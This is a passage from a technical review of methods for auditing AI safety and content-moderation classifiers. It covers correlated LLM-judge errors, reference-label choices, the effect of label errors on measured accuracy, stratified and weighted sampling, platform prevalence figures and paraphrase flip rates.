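Berlin and Swanda conclude that models follow a written specification more faithfully than people do. High unanimity supports that only if the models tend to make different mistakes, and there is good evidence that they don't. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. A hundred people had answered each question, and their majority answer served as the truth. The number of independent votes that k judges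 are worth is

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. It was 0.39, so the nine models were worth 2.2 votes. At the same correlation, three models would be worth 1.7. All nine agreed on 319 questions and were wrong on 9.1% of them. Had their errors been independent, they would almost never have been unanimous and wrong.

Kohli estimates that ten human labels were worth 5.8 votes on the same questions. Part of this advantage comes from treating the human majority's answer as correct.

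Berlin and Swanda used models from three companies because models from one family share biases. They treat disagreement as a way to find gaps in a specification, but they don't treat agreement as proof. They acknowledge that models of the same generation may share biases that this comparison would not expose. Using models from several companies helps less than one might expect, because the three most correlated pairs in Kohli's test all came from different companies. Claude and Gemini had the highest correlation (0.60).

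*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern across more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models were more likely to make the same errors. When the only labels are safe and unsafe, two models that both mislabel an item always give it the same label.

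Models may also agree because they all ignore the same part of a rule. Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, asked four models to apply one criterion at a time. A message asking how to get away with murder should be labelled unsafe under a criterion about harmful intent but safe under one about usable instructions, because it contains no instructions. Llama 3.1 flagged it under both. On a set of real messages to chatbots, when these two criteria required different labels, the four models got both right in only 6 to 17% of cases.

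Zhang and colleagues used short criteria and derived their reference labels from GPT-4.1's scores, but in a sample, the majority vote of five people matched those labels 84% of the time for intent and 98% for instructions. Berlin and Swanda also ask for separate labels on intent and content. Their longer documents may keep models from confusing the two, but three models could also agree unanimously because they all made that mistake.

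Sometimes the specification itself is wrong. The first version of the harassment specification excluded political criticism of public figures. Labels based on it missed 26 HarmBench conversations that human labelers had called harassment, 17 of which were requests to invent defamatory claims about named politicians. All four human labelers had flagged 23 of the 26. Models that applied this version perfectly would have agreed with one another, so the problem would have been visible only by comparison with the human labels. A later version reduced the false negative rate against those labels from 65% to 48%.

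Berlin and Swanda have a stronger reply on whether the models read the specification at all. They checked a sample of the 191 disagreements that remained between the three strongest models on WildChat, and in most of them each model cited a real provision, but the provisions supported different labels. They accept that better training would probably help people too, but add that retraining everyone after each revision costs too much, whereas a model reads the current version every time. Outsiders can't check the rulings, because Berlin and Swanda withheld the specifications on the grounds that they describe harmful behaviour in detail. The study makes a good case for writing rulings down and using models to find the gaps, but it is much weaker evidence that the models' labels are correct.

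### Four options for a reference label

The film piracy request would be safe by majority vote among the four people, unsafe by expert adjudication under the specification, and 25% unsafe if the reference were the distribution of the four people's labels. An auditor could also record a separate label for each group of people.

Majority vote is easy to apply and removes scattered mistakes. If three labellers are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 97.2% of the time. But voting can't correct a misreading most labellers share, as with piracy, or a shared bias, such as one about the author's dialect. It also removes considered minority views along with careless errors. Oesterling and colleagues found that most demographic groups in DICES followed some rule that identified conversations the group considered unsafe but the overall majority considered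 safe.

Expert adjudication suits an audit of whether a classifier applies a particular policy, because the experts know the policy and its past rulings. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a platform that requires a language model to pass a test on expert labels before its output counts towards any published metric. But experts are few and have their own blind spots. Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2023), in *All that Agrees Is Not Gold*, argue that experts know the institution's rules while ordinary raters know harms from experience. They cite a study in which community members recognized gang-related items in pictures that trained social work students had missed. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) traces disagreement between mental health experts to their different professional frameworks, so more training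 in the same task would be unlikely to remove it.

A distribution of raters' labels preserves the disagreement that a majority vote discards. *PluriHarms* (2026) argues for preserving it because averaging disagreement away leaves AI systems with a narrow set of values. The auditor then compares the raters' proportions with the classifier's probabilities instead of comparing two labels. One measure listed in *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) is the Manhattan distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions. If 60% of raters call a post unsafe and the classifier gives it a 90% chance of being unsafe, the distance is |0.9 − 0.6| + |0.1 − 0.4| = 0.6.

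Estimating the distribution of opinion requires many raters. If the public is evenly split, the share measured from five raters has a standard error of 22 percentage points, and 100 raters reduce it only to 5. The distribution also reflects influences other than raters' values. For *Just a Strange Pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues read 5,372 comments by raters of AI-generated images and found that distorted faces and poor image quality contributed to judgements of harm. Kraus and Kroll therefore reject the view that every answer to a subjective question is equally valid. Someone must also still choose a cut-off, because a platform has to either remove a post or leave it up.

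Labelling content separately for each group shows whose objections a classifier misses. This matters when small panels from different groups reach different verdicts, as they did for some of the DIVE images. However, earlier research reviewed in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) found that people's moral values and individual rating habits predict their safety labels better than demographics do, though these are expensive to collect. Group labels also do not settle what to do when groups disagree. Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding the rules of under-represented groups to those of the majority. Because their rules can only mark content as unsafe, this would add flags and could never clear a post that a group considers acceptable.

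For an audit against a written policy, expert labels with a recorded reason seem the best choice. Ideally, two experts label each item separately, so that their disagreements can show the auditor where the policy gives no answer. Some rules allow more than one defensible decision, and using a single label in those cases overstates the classifier's errors. If the question is how a classifier's decisions affect its users, expert labels cannot replace ratings from those users.

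### How errors in the reference label distort accuracy

Whichever option the auditor chooses, some reference labels will be wrong. Let a be the classifier's true accuracy and e the share of reference labels that are wrong. The classifier matches the reference when both are right or, with only two possible labels, when both are wrong. If the errors are independent, measured accuracy is

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e.

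A classifier that is 95% accurate therefore scores 0.95 × 0.92 + 0.05 × 0.08 = 87.8% against labels that are 8% wrong, and most of its apparent errors are mistakes in the reference labels. For a classifier with accuracy a and labels with error rate e, the formula simplifies to e + a(1 − 2e), so the gap between two classifiers' scores is multiplied by 1 − 2e while their order stays the same.

Correlated errors can raise measured accuracy. If a is the classifier's true accuracy, e is the reference's error rate, and c is the share of items that both get wrong, measured accuracy is a − e + 2c. Throughout the table, 8% of the reference labels are wrong.

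| True accuracy | Items that both get wrong | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 92.0% |
| 95% | 0.4% (independent errors) | 87.8% |
| 90% | 0.8% (independent errors) | 83.6% |
| 95% | 5% (all the classifier's errors) | 97.0% |
| 92% | 8% (all errors identical) | 100.0% |

The classifier in the last row is worse than the one in the second row but scores 12 points higher. A perfect classifier would score only 92% against these reference labels, so a score clearly above that means the classifier is repeating the labels' mistakes.

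This is a practical danger when the same people or models label both the training data and the test data. Berlin and Swanda recommend using their models' labels both to train smaller classifiers and to evaluate them. A small classifier could learn the larger models' mistakes and then be marked correct for repeating them. Kim and colleagues measured a related effect by using one model as a judge and treating its answers as correct when scoring other models. Models less accurate than the judge scored too high, especially if they came from the same company as the judge, and more accurate models scored too low.

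When unsafe items are rare, errors in the reference labels can distort measured recall far more than measured accuracy. Suppose 100 of 10,000 items are unsafe, and a classifier has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate. If 2% of the reference labels are wrong at random, 98 unsafe items and 198 safe ones are labelled unsafe. The classifier flags about 88 of those unsafe items and 2 of the safe ones, so its measured recall is 90 out of 296, or 30%. If the classifier's errors are correlated with those in the reference labels, measured recall can instead be too high. In an example from *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, the reference test misses half of all infections. A new test that actually detects 80% of infections appears to detect 80% if the two tests' errors are independent, and 96% if they are moderately correlated.

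If the errors are independent and the auditor knows e, solving the formula for a gives the true accuracy: (0.878 − 0.08) / 0.84 = 0.95. Medical statisticians use similar corrections for recall and the false positive rate. Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2021), in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, simulated two of them. One worked well with independent errors but could give impossible values, such as a recall above 100%, when prevalence was below 10% or above 90%. Both failed when the errors were clearly correlated. Unsafe content is usually well below 10% of real traffic, and classifiers are often trained on labels much like those used to test them, which can make the errors correlated. These corrections are therefore least dependable in the conditions safety auditors usually face.

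Checking the labels again is safer, as long as the auditor also checks items on which the classifier and the reference agree. Correcting only the disagreements can only raise the score, because any mistakes the two share are among the items on which they agree. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) accepted corrected answers alongside the original labels of a difficult test set for ordinary image recognition, and the score of the best of 103 models rose from 62.5% to 70.5%. About half of that model's original errors were on images for which the test set had accepted no correct answer. This scoring method can't lower a score either, because it still accepts the original labels. The 8-point gain therefore reflects correct answers that had been marked wrong, but doesn't subtract any credit the model received for matching wrong labels.

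## Which items should be checked, and how many?

Careful labels are expensive, so an auditor may be able to check only a few thousand items out of millions. The choice of items determines which error rates the audit can estimate, and how closely.

### Random samples and flagged items

In a simple random sample, every item has the same chance of selection. This gives unbiased estimates, but nearly all the items labelled are safe. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) calculates how many random items an auditor must label to estimate prevalence to within 20% of its true value with 95% confidence. The last column follows from the other two.

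| Prevalence | Items to label | Unsafe items among them |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 865 | 87 |
| 5.9% | 1,532 | 90 |
| 1% | 9,508 | 95 |
| 0.1% | 95,941 | 96 |

The auditor always needs to find roughly 90 unsafe items. At a prevalence of 0.1%, this requires labelling almost 96,000 safe ones as well.

Checking only flagged items finds unsafe content much faster, but it can't show what the classifier missed. If 80% of the flagged items are unsafe, the classifier may have found most of the unsafe content or only a small part of it. Wei and colleagues built a crude filter from ten keywords and ran it on 1.7 million comments from news sites. It removed about 57,000 comments, of which 58% were toxic, but it caught only 33% of all the toxic comments. Its accuracy was still nearly 95% because most comments were harmless.

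Published figures can cause the same confusion. YouTube's *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate* reports that automated flagging detects 94% of all violating content. The company's enforcement data, as described in Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*, break down removed videos by who or what flagged them first. The 94% is therefore probably a share of removed videos, which excludes violating content that nobody found.

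User reports don't fill the gap, since people seldom report content they went looking for. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) found only a weak correlation between prevalence and confirmed user reports at the image-sharing platform Pinterest.

### Estimating recall from two samples

An auditor who wants recall has to sample the unflagged items too. Suppose a classifier has flagged 20,000 of 1,000,000 items, and the auditor draws a random sample from each group. (Statisticians call such groups strata.)

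| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 20,000 | 980,000 |
| Checked | 500 | 2,000 |
| Found unsafe | 400 | 10 |
| Weight of each checked item | 40 | 490 |
| Estimated unsafe items | 16,000 | 4,900 |

Each checked item's weight is the inverse of its selection probability. A flagged item had a 1 in 40 chance of selection, so each one checked counts as 40 items. Estimated prevalence is 20,900 / 1,000,000, or 2.09%, and estimated recall is 16,000 / 20,900, or 77%. Without the weights, the same checks would give estimates of 16% for prevalence and 98% for recall.

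The recall estimate depends heavily on just ten misses. The Wilson interval, which works better than the textbook formula when counts are small, shows how much. For k unsafe items among n checked, with p̂ = k/n and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n).

For the unflagged stratum, this gives a range of 0.27% to 0.92%, or roughly 2,700 to 9,000 missed items. That uncertainty alone means recall could be anywhere from about 64% to 86%. The uncertainty in the flagged stratum changes recall by less than two percentage points.

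A simple random sample of 2,500 items, with about 52 unsafe items of which 40 were flagged, would have given almost the same interval for recall. Sampling flagged and unflagged items separately greatly improves the estimate of precision, which now uses 500 flagged items instead of about 50, and nearly halves the uncertainty in prevalence. It does little for recall because misses are still just as rare among the unflagged items.

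### Dividing the unflagged items by score

Most classifiers produce a score, and misses tend to collect just below the threshold. Here the auditor spends the same 2,000 checks differently.

| Unflagged items | Highest-scoring 5% | Other 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 49,000 | 931,000 |
| Checked | 500 | 1,500 |
| Found unsafe | 50 | 0 |
| Estimated misses | 4,900 | 0 |

Estimated recall is still 77%, but the interval narrows to about 68–81%. This interval combines the two Wilson intervals by taking the square root of the summed squared distances between estimate and limit. Most of the remaining uncertainty at the lower end comes from the low-scoring items, because finding none unsafe among 1,500 is still compatible with a rate of 0.26%, or about 2,400 misses. An auditor who skipped this stratum would be assuming that the classifier never gives unsafe content a low score, which is a bad assumption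 for content such as new slang.

In general, if stratum h holds N_h of the N items and the auditor checks n_h of them, the estimated prevalence and its variance are

p̂ = Σ_h (N_h/N) p̂_h

Var(p̂) ≈ Σ_h (N_h/N)² p̂_h(1 − p̂_h)/n_h.

The variance is smallest when n_h is proportional to N_h √(p_h(1 − p_h)), so large strata and strata with mixed content should get the most checks. Because the p_h are not known in advance, Wei and colleagues recommend cutting the score range into equally large groups and labelling a small pilot sample in each to find roughly where the unsafe items are. In their simulation on news comments, the best arrangement needed about half as many labels as a random sample, but using too many groups wasted labels on the pilots. The scores can come from any model, including a poor or biased one, because people still label every sampled item, though a poor model saves less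 work.

Wei and colleagues also tried this on Reddit, using a scoring model trained on one forum to sample comments from six others. This would have cut the number of labels needed by 15% to 42%. They estimated that moderators removed 10% of personal attacks on the politics forum and 84% on the legal advice forum. These are upper bounds, because they couldn't see why moderators had removed a comment and counted every removal as a personal attack. The legal advice moderators also remove many off-topic comments. If only a tenth of their removals were personal attacks, the share of attacks removed would be about 34%, far outside the published interval of 81–86%, because intervals of this kind account only for sampling error.

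Strata in which the auditor finds no disagreements need particular care. Berlin and Swanda used 200 suspected positives and 1,000 likely negatives per category from WildChat. For harassment, they reported a 57-fold drop in disagreement, from 22.9 to 0.4 per 1,000, with a margin of ±0.3 on the second figure. A single disagreement among the negatives would have added about 1 per 1,000, so there can't have been any. They calculated the margin with a bootstrap, which misses the uncertainty about the negatives because resampling 1,000 agreements only produces agreements. By the Wilson formula, finding no disagreements in 1,000 is compatible with a rate of up to 3.8 per 1,000, so the true reduction could be closer to sixfold.

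### Giving each item its own chance of selection

Auditors can also skip the strata and let the chance of selection rise smoothly with the score. Dobi and colleagues describe how Pinterest does this every day. An item with C views and a risk score s gets the sampling weight

w = C^ν (s^γ + ε),

and its chance of selection on each draw is w divided by the sum of all weights. The small constant ε keeps every item selectable. With y equal to 1 for an unsafe item and 0 for a safe one, the estimated share of views that went to unsafe content is

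θ̂ = Σ (C_i y_i / p_i) / Σ (C_i / p_i),

where p_i is the item's chance of selection and the sums run over the sample. Pinterest sets ν and γ to 1. Over a year of daily runs in three policy areas, its samples contained 6 to 11 times as many unsafe items as sampling by views alone would have produced.

Raising γ further finds more unsafe items but eventually makes the estimate worse. If two items have equal views, one scoring 0.9 is 90 times as likely to be drawn as one scoring 0.01 when γ is 1, and about 66 million times as likely when γ is 4. If a low-scoring item is drawn and turns out to be unsafe, its weight dominates the estimate. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, raising γ from 0 to 1 narrowed the interval by 46%. When γ was 4, a fifth of the sampled items were unsafe, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as when γ was 1.

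Out-of-date scores do less damage. When Dobi and colleagues severely degraded the scores in the simulation, the interval widened by 63%, but the estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true value.

### Comparing groups and types of input

A comparison between groups needs enough items in each group. To detect a difference between two error rates p₁ and p₂ with 80% power, at the usual 5% significance level, the number needed per group is about

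n = (1.96 + 0.84)² [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

Distinguishing a false positive rate of 4% from one of 6% takes 7.85 × 0.0948 / 0.0004, or about 1,860 safe items per group. Distinguishing 4% from 5% would take about 6,700. Comparing every pair among ten groups requires 45 comparisons, and the Bonferroni correction for multiple tests raises the 1,860 to about 4,000. The formula treats items as independent, so 1,860 posts by a few dozen prolific authors would provide much less information.

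Miss rates are harder to compare because they require unsafe items from each group. Telling a 20% miss rate from a 30% one takes about 290 unsafe items per group. If 1% of items are unsafe, auditors sampling at random would have to label about 29,000 items per group, so they have to oversample high-scoring items here as well. Where they can, they should use scores from a model other than the one under audit. If the audited classifier gives low scores to threats against one group, a sample weighted towards its high scores will contain few of those threats, and the group's miss rate will have a very wide interval.

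A random sample may contain too few items of one input type to measure how often the classifier misses unsafe ones. If 4% of the unflagged items are images paired with text, a random sample of 2,000 will include about 80 such pairs. Even if the auditor finds no misses among those 80, nearly one in twenty of all unflagged pairs could still be unsafe. Sampling text, images and pairs separately fixes this, provided the auditor reweights the results before reporting an overall figure. The sample of pairs should also include many with low scores, because some images and text are unsafe only in combination, and a system that scores them separately may rate both harmless.

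### Combining a few human labels with many machine labels

A language model can label 100,000 items for much less than people would charge, but its mistakes would bias the estimate. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, show how to keep the large sample and remove the bias. People label n items. The model labels those and N others. The estimate is the model's average on the large set, minus its average error on the items that people labelled:

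θ̂ = (1/N) Σ f(X̃_i) − (1/n) Σ [f(X_i) − Y_i],

where f is the model's label, Y is the human label, X̃ marks the items with only a machine label and X those with both. The 95% interval is

θ̂ ± 1.96 √(σ²_(f−Y)/n + σ²_f/N),

where σ²_(f−Y) is the variance of the model's errors and σ²_f that of its labels. Survey statisticians have long known the same formula as the difference estimator.

Suppose a model flags 2.5% of 100,000 items as unsafe. People check 2,000 other items and find 40 unsafe, while the model flags 52 of the 2,000, including 34 of those 40. The model overstates prevalence by 12 in 2,000, or 0.6 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 1.9%, give or take 0.49 points. The human labels alone would give 2.0%, give or take 0.61 points, and it would take about 3,150 of them to match the narrower interval.

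That saving is useful but modest, and when unsafe content is rare, the method can easily widen the interval instead. The interval shrinks only if the model's errors vary less than the human labels do, which in practice means the model must make fewer mistakes than there are unsafe items. Llama Guard 4, with the 69% recall and 11% false positive rate that Hugging Face lists, would not meet this condition if 2% of items were unsafe. The interval would be 2.3 times as wide as with human labels alone.

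*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) sets out a later version of the formula, which multiplies every machine label by a number λ. The estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ, and with a well-chosen λ its variance is never larger than with human labels alone. For Llama Guard 4 in this example, the best λ is about 0.1, and the machine labels would reduce the variance by only 6%.

The method has two main conditions. The items that people label must come from the same population as the rest, so the auditor can't use a batch of flagged posts or last year's test set without correcting for the difference. The model must also be independent of the human-labelled items. If engineers tuned its prompt on those items, the model will make unusually few mistakes on them and the correction will be too small. The human labels must be correct too, because the method corrects the model towards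 them.

An older method, from *Uncertainty Estimation For Community Standards Violation In Online Social Networks* (2020), uses a small labelled subset to estimate how likely an item with a given score is to be unsafe, then applies those estimates to all the scores. The resulting range depends on a probabilistic model of the classifier's errors, whereas prediction-powered inference makes no assumption about them.

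Outside audits already combine model and human labels. *Hate Speech Still Pays on YouTube. Regulators Should Follow the Money* (Woods, 2026) describes an audit by the Global Disinformation Index, where Woods is policy research director. Five language models labelled 19,297 YouTube videos, and analysts reviewed 200 of them. Woods doesn't report how the 200 were chosen or how many the analysts overruled. If the sample was random and they overruled the models on ten, between 2.7% and 9% of all the labels could be wrong, or about 530 to 1,730 videos. The audit also used a broader definition of hate speech than YouTube's, so its count doesn't measure how well YouTube enforces its own rules.

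### How platforms estimate prevalence

Large platforms mostly count views rather than items. A violating video with 10,000 views then counts as much as 10,000 violating videos with one view each, and a video nobody watched isn't counted. Google's *Transparency Report* describes how the company samples YouTube views, sends the videos to reviewers and adds up their decisions. Snap publishes similar figures, as does Meta in its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

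| Content | Period | Share of views |
|---|---|---|
| Nudity and sexual activity, Facebook | Q2 2026 | 0.07–0.08% |
| Violent and graphic content, Facebook | Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% |
| Violent and graphic content, Instagram | Q2 2026 | 0.14–0.15% |
| All violations, Snapchat | Second half of 2025 | about 0.01% |
| All violations, YouTube | Q4 2020 | 0.16–0.18% |

Each company applies its own rules and could lower its rate simply by permitting more content, so the figures cannot be used to rank the platforms. YouTube's rate excludes spam, and it rose slightly in early 2025 after the company tightened its gambling policy.

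The narrow ranges also imply more certainty than the labels support. If 0.07–0.08% were a 95% interval from a simple random sample, Meta would have had to label over a million views. Even then, the interval would not account for reviewers' mistakes. If the true prevalence were 0.1%, reviewers who caught 90% of violations and wrongly flagged one in a thousand safe views would report 0.19%.

Labelling changes have moved the figures in Meta's own reports. On Instagram, the measured prevalence of nudity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025, which Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes to changes in reviewer training and workflows. Better training had also raised the figure for violent content on Facebook in 2024, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024). In March 2026, Meta announced that its next reports would reflect the use of AI tools in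 measuring prevalence. Facebook's nudity figure then fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%. Meta attributes the fall to language models that closed gaps in enforcement. That may be right, but a change in who or what labels the sample could produce a fall of the same size.

Published rates of violent content on Facebook cover a longer period. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* gives 0.06–0.07% for the end of 2024 and 0.09% for early 2025. Meta later reported 0.19–0.20% for the third quarter of 2025, 0.15–0.16% for the fourth and 0.20–0.21% for the second quarter of 2026. At different times, the company has cited more sharing of such content, its efforts to reduce enforcement mistakes, adjustments to its detection technology and real-world events. Readers can't separate these causes using the published rate.

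Prevalence covers only content that was still visible, so it leaves out wrongful removals. Meta reports those separately. Its enforcement precision, the share of removals that were correct, was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. It also put wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of all content produced in the third quarter of 2025. The two figures are compatible because Meta removes less than 1% of content, and about a tenth of those removals are mistakes. With hundreds of billions of items a quarter, 0.1% could still mean hundreds of millions of wrongful removals.

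Outsiders can't work out recall by comparing removals with prevalence either, because companies count removals in items and prevalence in views. Counting views also understates harm to small audiences, since a threat that only its target reads adds one view to the total.

### Repeating an audit

Small audits are poor at detecting change. If an auditor repeated the first worked example, again checking 500 flagged and 2,000 unflagged items, recall would have to change by about 22 percentage points for the comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting the change.

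Pinterest can detect much smaller changes in prevalence because it labels so much. Dobi and colleagues compare one seven-day average with another. If the daily 95% interval is θ ± h, the smallest relative change they can detect with 80% power is about

0.76 × h/θ.

With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, mostly from a language model, this comes to 5 to 6.5%, depending on the policy. Dobi and colleagues treat the formula as a best case because errors on successive days are often related. They attribute daily swings in many policy areas less to sampling than to inconsistent labelling and shifts in topic, which extra labels can't fix.

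When a figure changes, the auditor must find out whether the content, the classifier or the labelling changed. A fresh sample reflects all three. Rerunning the classifier on stored items shows whether the classifier changed, which matters for services such as OpenAI's, where the company upgrades the model behind the scores. Having today's reviewers relabel part of an old sample shows whether the labelling changed, and would have shown how much of Instagram's apparent rise in nudity came from new reviewer training. Pinterest keeps its sampled items, weights and labels for this purpose. After an alert, it relabels the same items and sends the most influential positives to experts before it accepts the change as real.

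## Does a text classifier label the same content consistently?

An auditor can also check a classifier's consistency within a single audit. For text, there are four tests.

| Test | What changes | What a different label may indicate |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat | Nothing | Randomness in the system |
| Rewording | The words, but not the meaning | Sensitivity to style |
| Translation | The language | Weak coverage of a language, or a bad translation |
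| Another classifier or a later version | The model | Different rules, thresholds or errors |

These tests cover ordinary variation in how people write. Messages that someone has disguised to get past a filter are a separate problem.

### The flip rate

The flip rate is the share of items whose label changes:

flip rate = (1/N) Σ 1[label(x_i) ≠ label(x_i′)],

where x_i′ is the second version of item x_i, and the bracket counts 1 if the labels differ and 0 if they match. In the fourth test the text stays the same and the two labels come from different models.

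The change in the share of items flagged can understate inconsistency because label changes in opposite directions cancel out. If rewording turns 60 of 1,000 posts from unsafe to safe and 50 others from safe to unsafe, the flip rate is 11%, but the share flagged falls by only one percentage point.

Flip rates also depend on how many variants the auditor tries. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) counts an item as flipped if any of its paraphrases gets a different label from the original. If each of ten paraphrases had an independent 5% chance of getting a different label, about 40% of items would count as flipped.

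In real traffic, most content scores far from the threshold, so an overall flip rate mainly describes easy cases. Pinneri and Louizos therefore split their results by the original answer's score. They had a small language model write chatbot answers and paraphrase them, then ran six guard models on the answers and paraphrases. The score is the probability that an answer is safe, and the threshold is 0.5.

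| Items that flipped, by original score | 0–0.25 (unsafe) | 0.25–0.75 (near the threshold) | 0.75–1 (safe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 50.0% | 83.3% | 0.25% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 75.0% | 76.9% | 0.80% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | 60.0% | 23.6% | 0.06% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B | 35.7% | 48.6% | 0.77% |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 38.9% | 50.0% | 0.58% |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 53.1% | 51.4% | 0.49% |

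Flips in the middle column are unsurprising because a small change in score is enough to cross the threshold. Flips in the left column are more worrying because the original labels had high confidence. However, the left column's percentages may come from very few answers, since small counts tend to produce values like 50%, 75% and 60%. The same model also wrote the paraphrases and checked that they kept the meaning, so some may have been milder than the originals.

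Pinneri and Louizos report an average flip rate of 44.5% for the larger Llama Guard. This is the unweighted mean of the rates for answers scored as safe, near the threshold and unsafe. If those groups made up 95%, 3% and 2% of answers, the overall rate would be 3.7%. An auditor should report the overall rate, the rate near the threshold and the number of items each is based on.

A classifier's flip rate can also fall without its labels becoming more accurate. When Pinneri and Louizos trained the guards to give every paraphrase the average score of its set, flips became rare near the threshold, but the scores drifted towards "safe" and accuracy fell slightly.

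### Running the same input twice

Temperature controls how randomly a language model chooses words. Even at zero, where the same input should always give the same output, outputs can vary. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), the chatbot model Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same answer on every run for only 17.6% of prompts at temperature zero, probably because of rounding differences on the graphics chips. A judge built on Claude also gave mixed labels to identical copies of an answer, for 1 of 643 prompts when the answers came from a Llama model and 9 of 154 when they came from Qwen.

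Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, ran general-purpose models three times on each record of an AI agent's actions. At temperature zero, two runs on the same record disagreed between 0.7% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 6.8% (GPT-5.4-mini) of the time. When one run differs from the other two, two of the three pairs disagree, so a rate of 6.8% means that about one record in ten got mixed labels. Weng and colleagues deliberately included many ambiguous records, so the rate on typical content would probably be lower.

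Any other test needs a baseline, which is the share of labels that change when the classifier is rerun on identical text. If 7% change on a rerun, a flip rate of 8% after rewording is little evidence that the wording affected the labels.

### Rewording comments: the NAACL 2025 study

Achara and Chhabra (*Watching the AI Watchdogs*, NAACL 2025) tested four commercial services whose models are not public: OpenAI's text-moderation-007, Google Jigsaw's Perspective, Google Cloud's text moderation and Clarifai's. They used OpenAI's own yes-or-no flag and a score threshold of 0.5 for the other three.

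Most of the comments came from a public Jigsaw data set for detecting toxicity. Achara and Chhabra took the comments that mention a single group and sorted them by whether that group is defined by gender, ethnicity, disability or sexual orientation. They added 1,147 comments from left-leaning and right-leaning Reddit forums.

They changed the comments either by back-translation, using software to translate a randomly chosen sentence into German and back into English, or by asking GPT-3.5 Turbo to rewrite the comment. The table shows how much the share of flagged comments changed, in percentage points, first for back-translation and then for rewriting.

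| Comments | OpenAI | Perspective | Google Cloud | Clarifai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 4.9 / 20.1 | 1.3 / 7.3 | 3.9 / 12.4 | 1.7 / 6.0 |
| Ethnicity | 5.7 / 28.3 | 1.8 / 10.2 | 4.8 / 16.2 | 1.7 / 5.4 |
| Disability | 4.7 / 21.4 | 1.7 / 11.0 | 2.8 / 8.8 | 2.3 / 10.0 |
| Sexual orientation | 5.7 / 31.8 | 2.6 / 14.4 | 3.7 / 14.6 | 2.9 / 8.9 |
| Reddit politics | 5.7 / 20.1 | 1.8 / 14.0 | 6.4 / 17.4 | 2.3 / 12.8 |

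OpenAI's classifier had the largest net change in nine of the ten comparisons. Flips in opposite directions cancel out in these figures, which matters most for Google Cloud, where rewriting changed labels about equally in both directions. For the other three classifiers, most changes after rewriting were from unsafe to safe. After the rewrite, OpenAI's classifier flagged only 35% of the Reddit comments it had flagged before.

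GPT-3.5 tends to make comments milder when it rewrites them, and a classifier that drops its flag after such a change may well be right rather than inconsistent. For example, GPT-3.5 turned "crap" into "low-quality products" and "a NASTY WOMAN" into "one fierce woman". Achara and Chhabra checked 300 harmful comments by hand and found that rewriting had made 19 of the 200 from Jigsaw and 16 of the 100 from Reddit harmless. That is too few to explain the flags that OpenAI's classifier dropped on Reddit comments, but a comment can also become milder without becoming harmless. Milder wording is less of a concern for the back-translation figures, although those come from changing only one sentence per comment.

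The study also measured fairness in two ways. Demographic parity difference is the gap between two groups' flag rates,

|P(flag | minority) − P(flag | majority)|,

where the majority is men, white people, people with physical disabilities or heterosexual people, and the minority is everyone else in the same data set. Conditional statistical parity is the same gap among comparable comments only, here those that a separate model rated as negative towards the group they mention (67% of the total). Zero is the fairest value for both. OpenAI's classifier had the largest gaps and Google Cloud's the smallest, and all four services did worst on sexual orientation. For OpenAI, Achara and Chhabra also compared comments that mention one attribute with comments that mention gender as well.

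| OpenAI, demographic parity difference | That attribute alone | With gender as well |
|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity | 0.051 | 0.104 |
| Disability | 0.033 | 0.065 |
| Sexual orientation | 0.132 | 0.171 |

The gap for gender itself went the other way, from 0.074 alone to between 0.035 and 0.056 in the combined sets.

A gap of 0.132 means the two groups' flag rates differ by 13 percentage points. It doesn't show that the classifier is wrong, because neither measure accounts for whether a comment was toxic. If comments that mention gay people contain more abuse, an accurate classifier will flag more of them. Achara and Chhabra's baseline, which labels comments at random, scores almost perfectly on both measures. The results also depend on the threshold. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.7 made Perspective look fairer and Google Cloud less fair.

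### Rewording the policy

Models given a policy at run time can also change their labels when someone rewords the policy without changing its meaning. Weng and colleagues tested this with rewrites that three annotators had all judged equivalent. The last two columns show how far the flip rate exceeded the repeat rate, in percentage points.

| Model | Repeat rate | All equivalent rewrites | Moving the exceptions to the front |
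|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | +1.1 | +2.7 |
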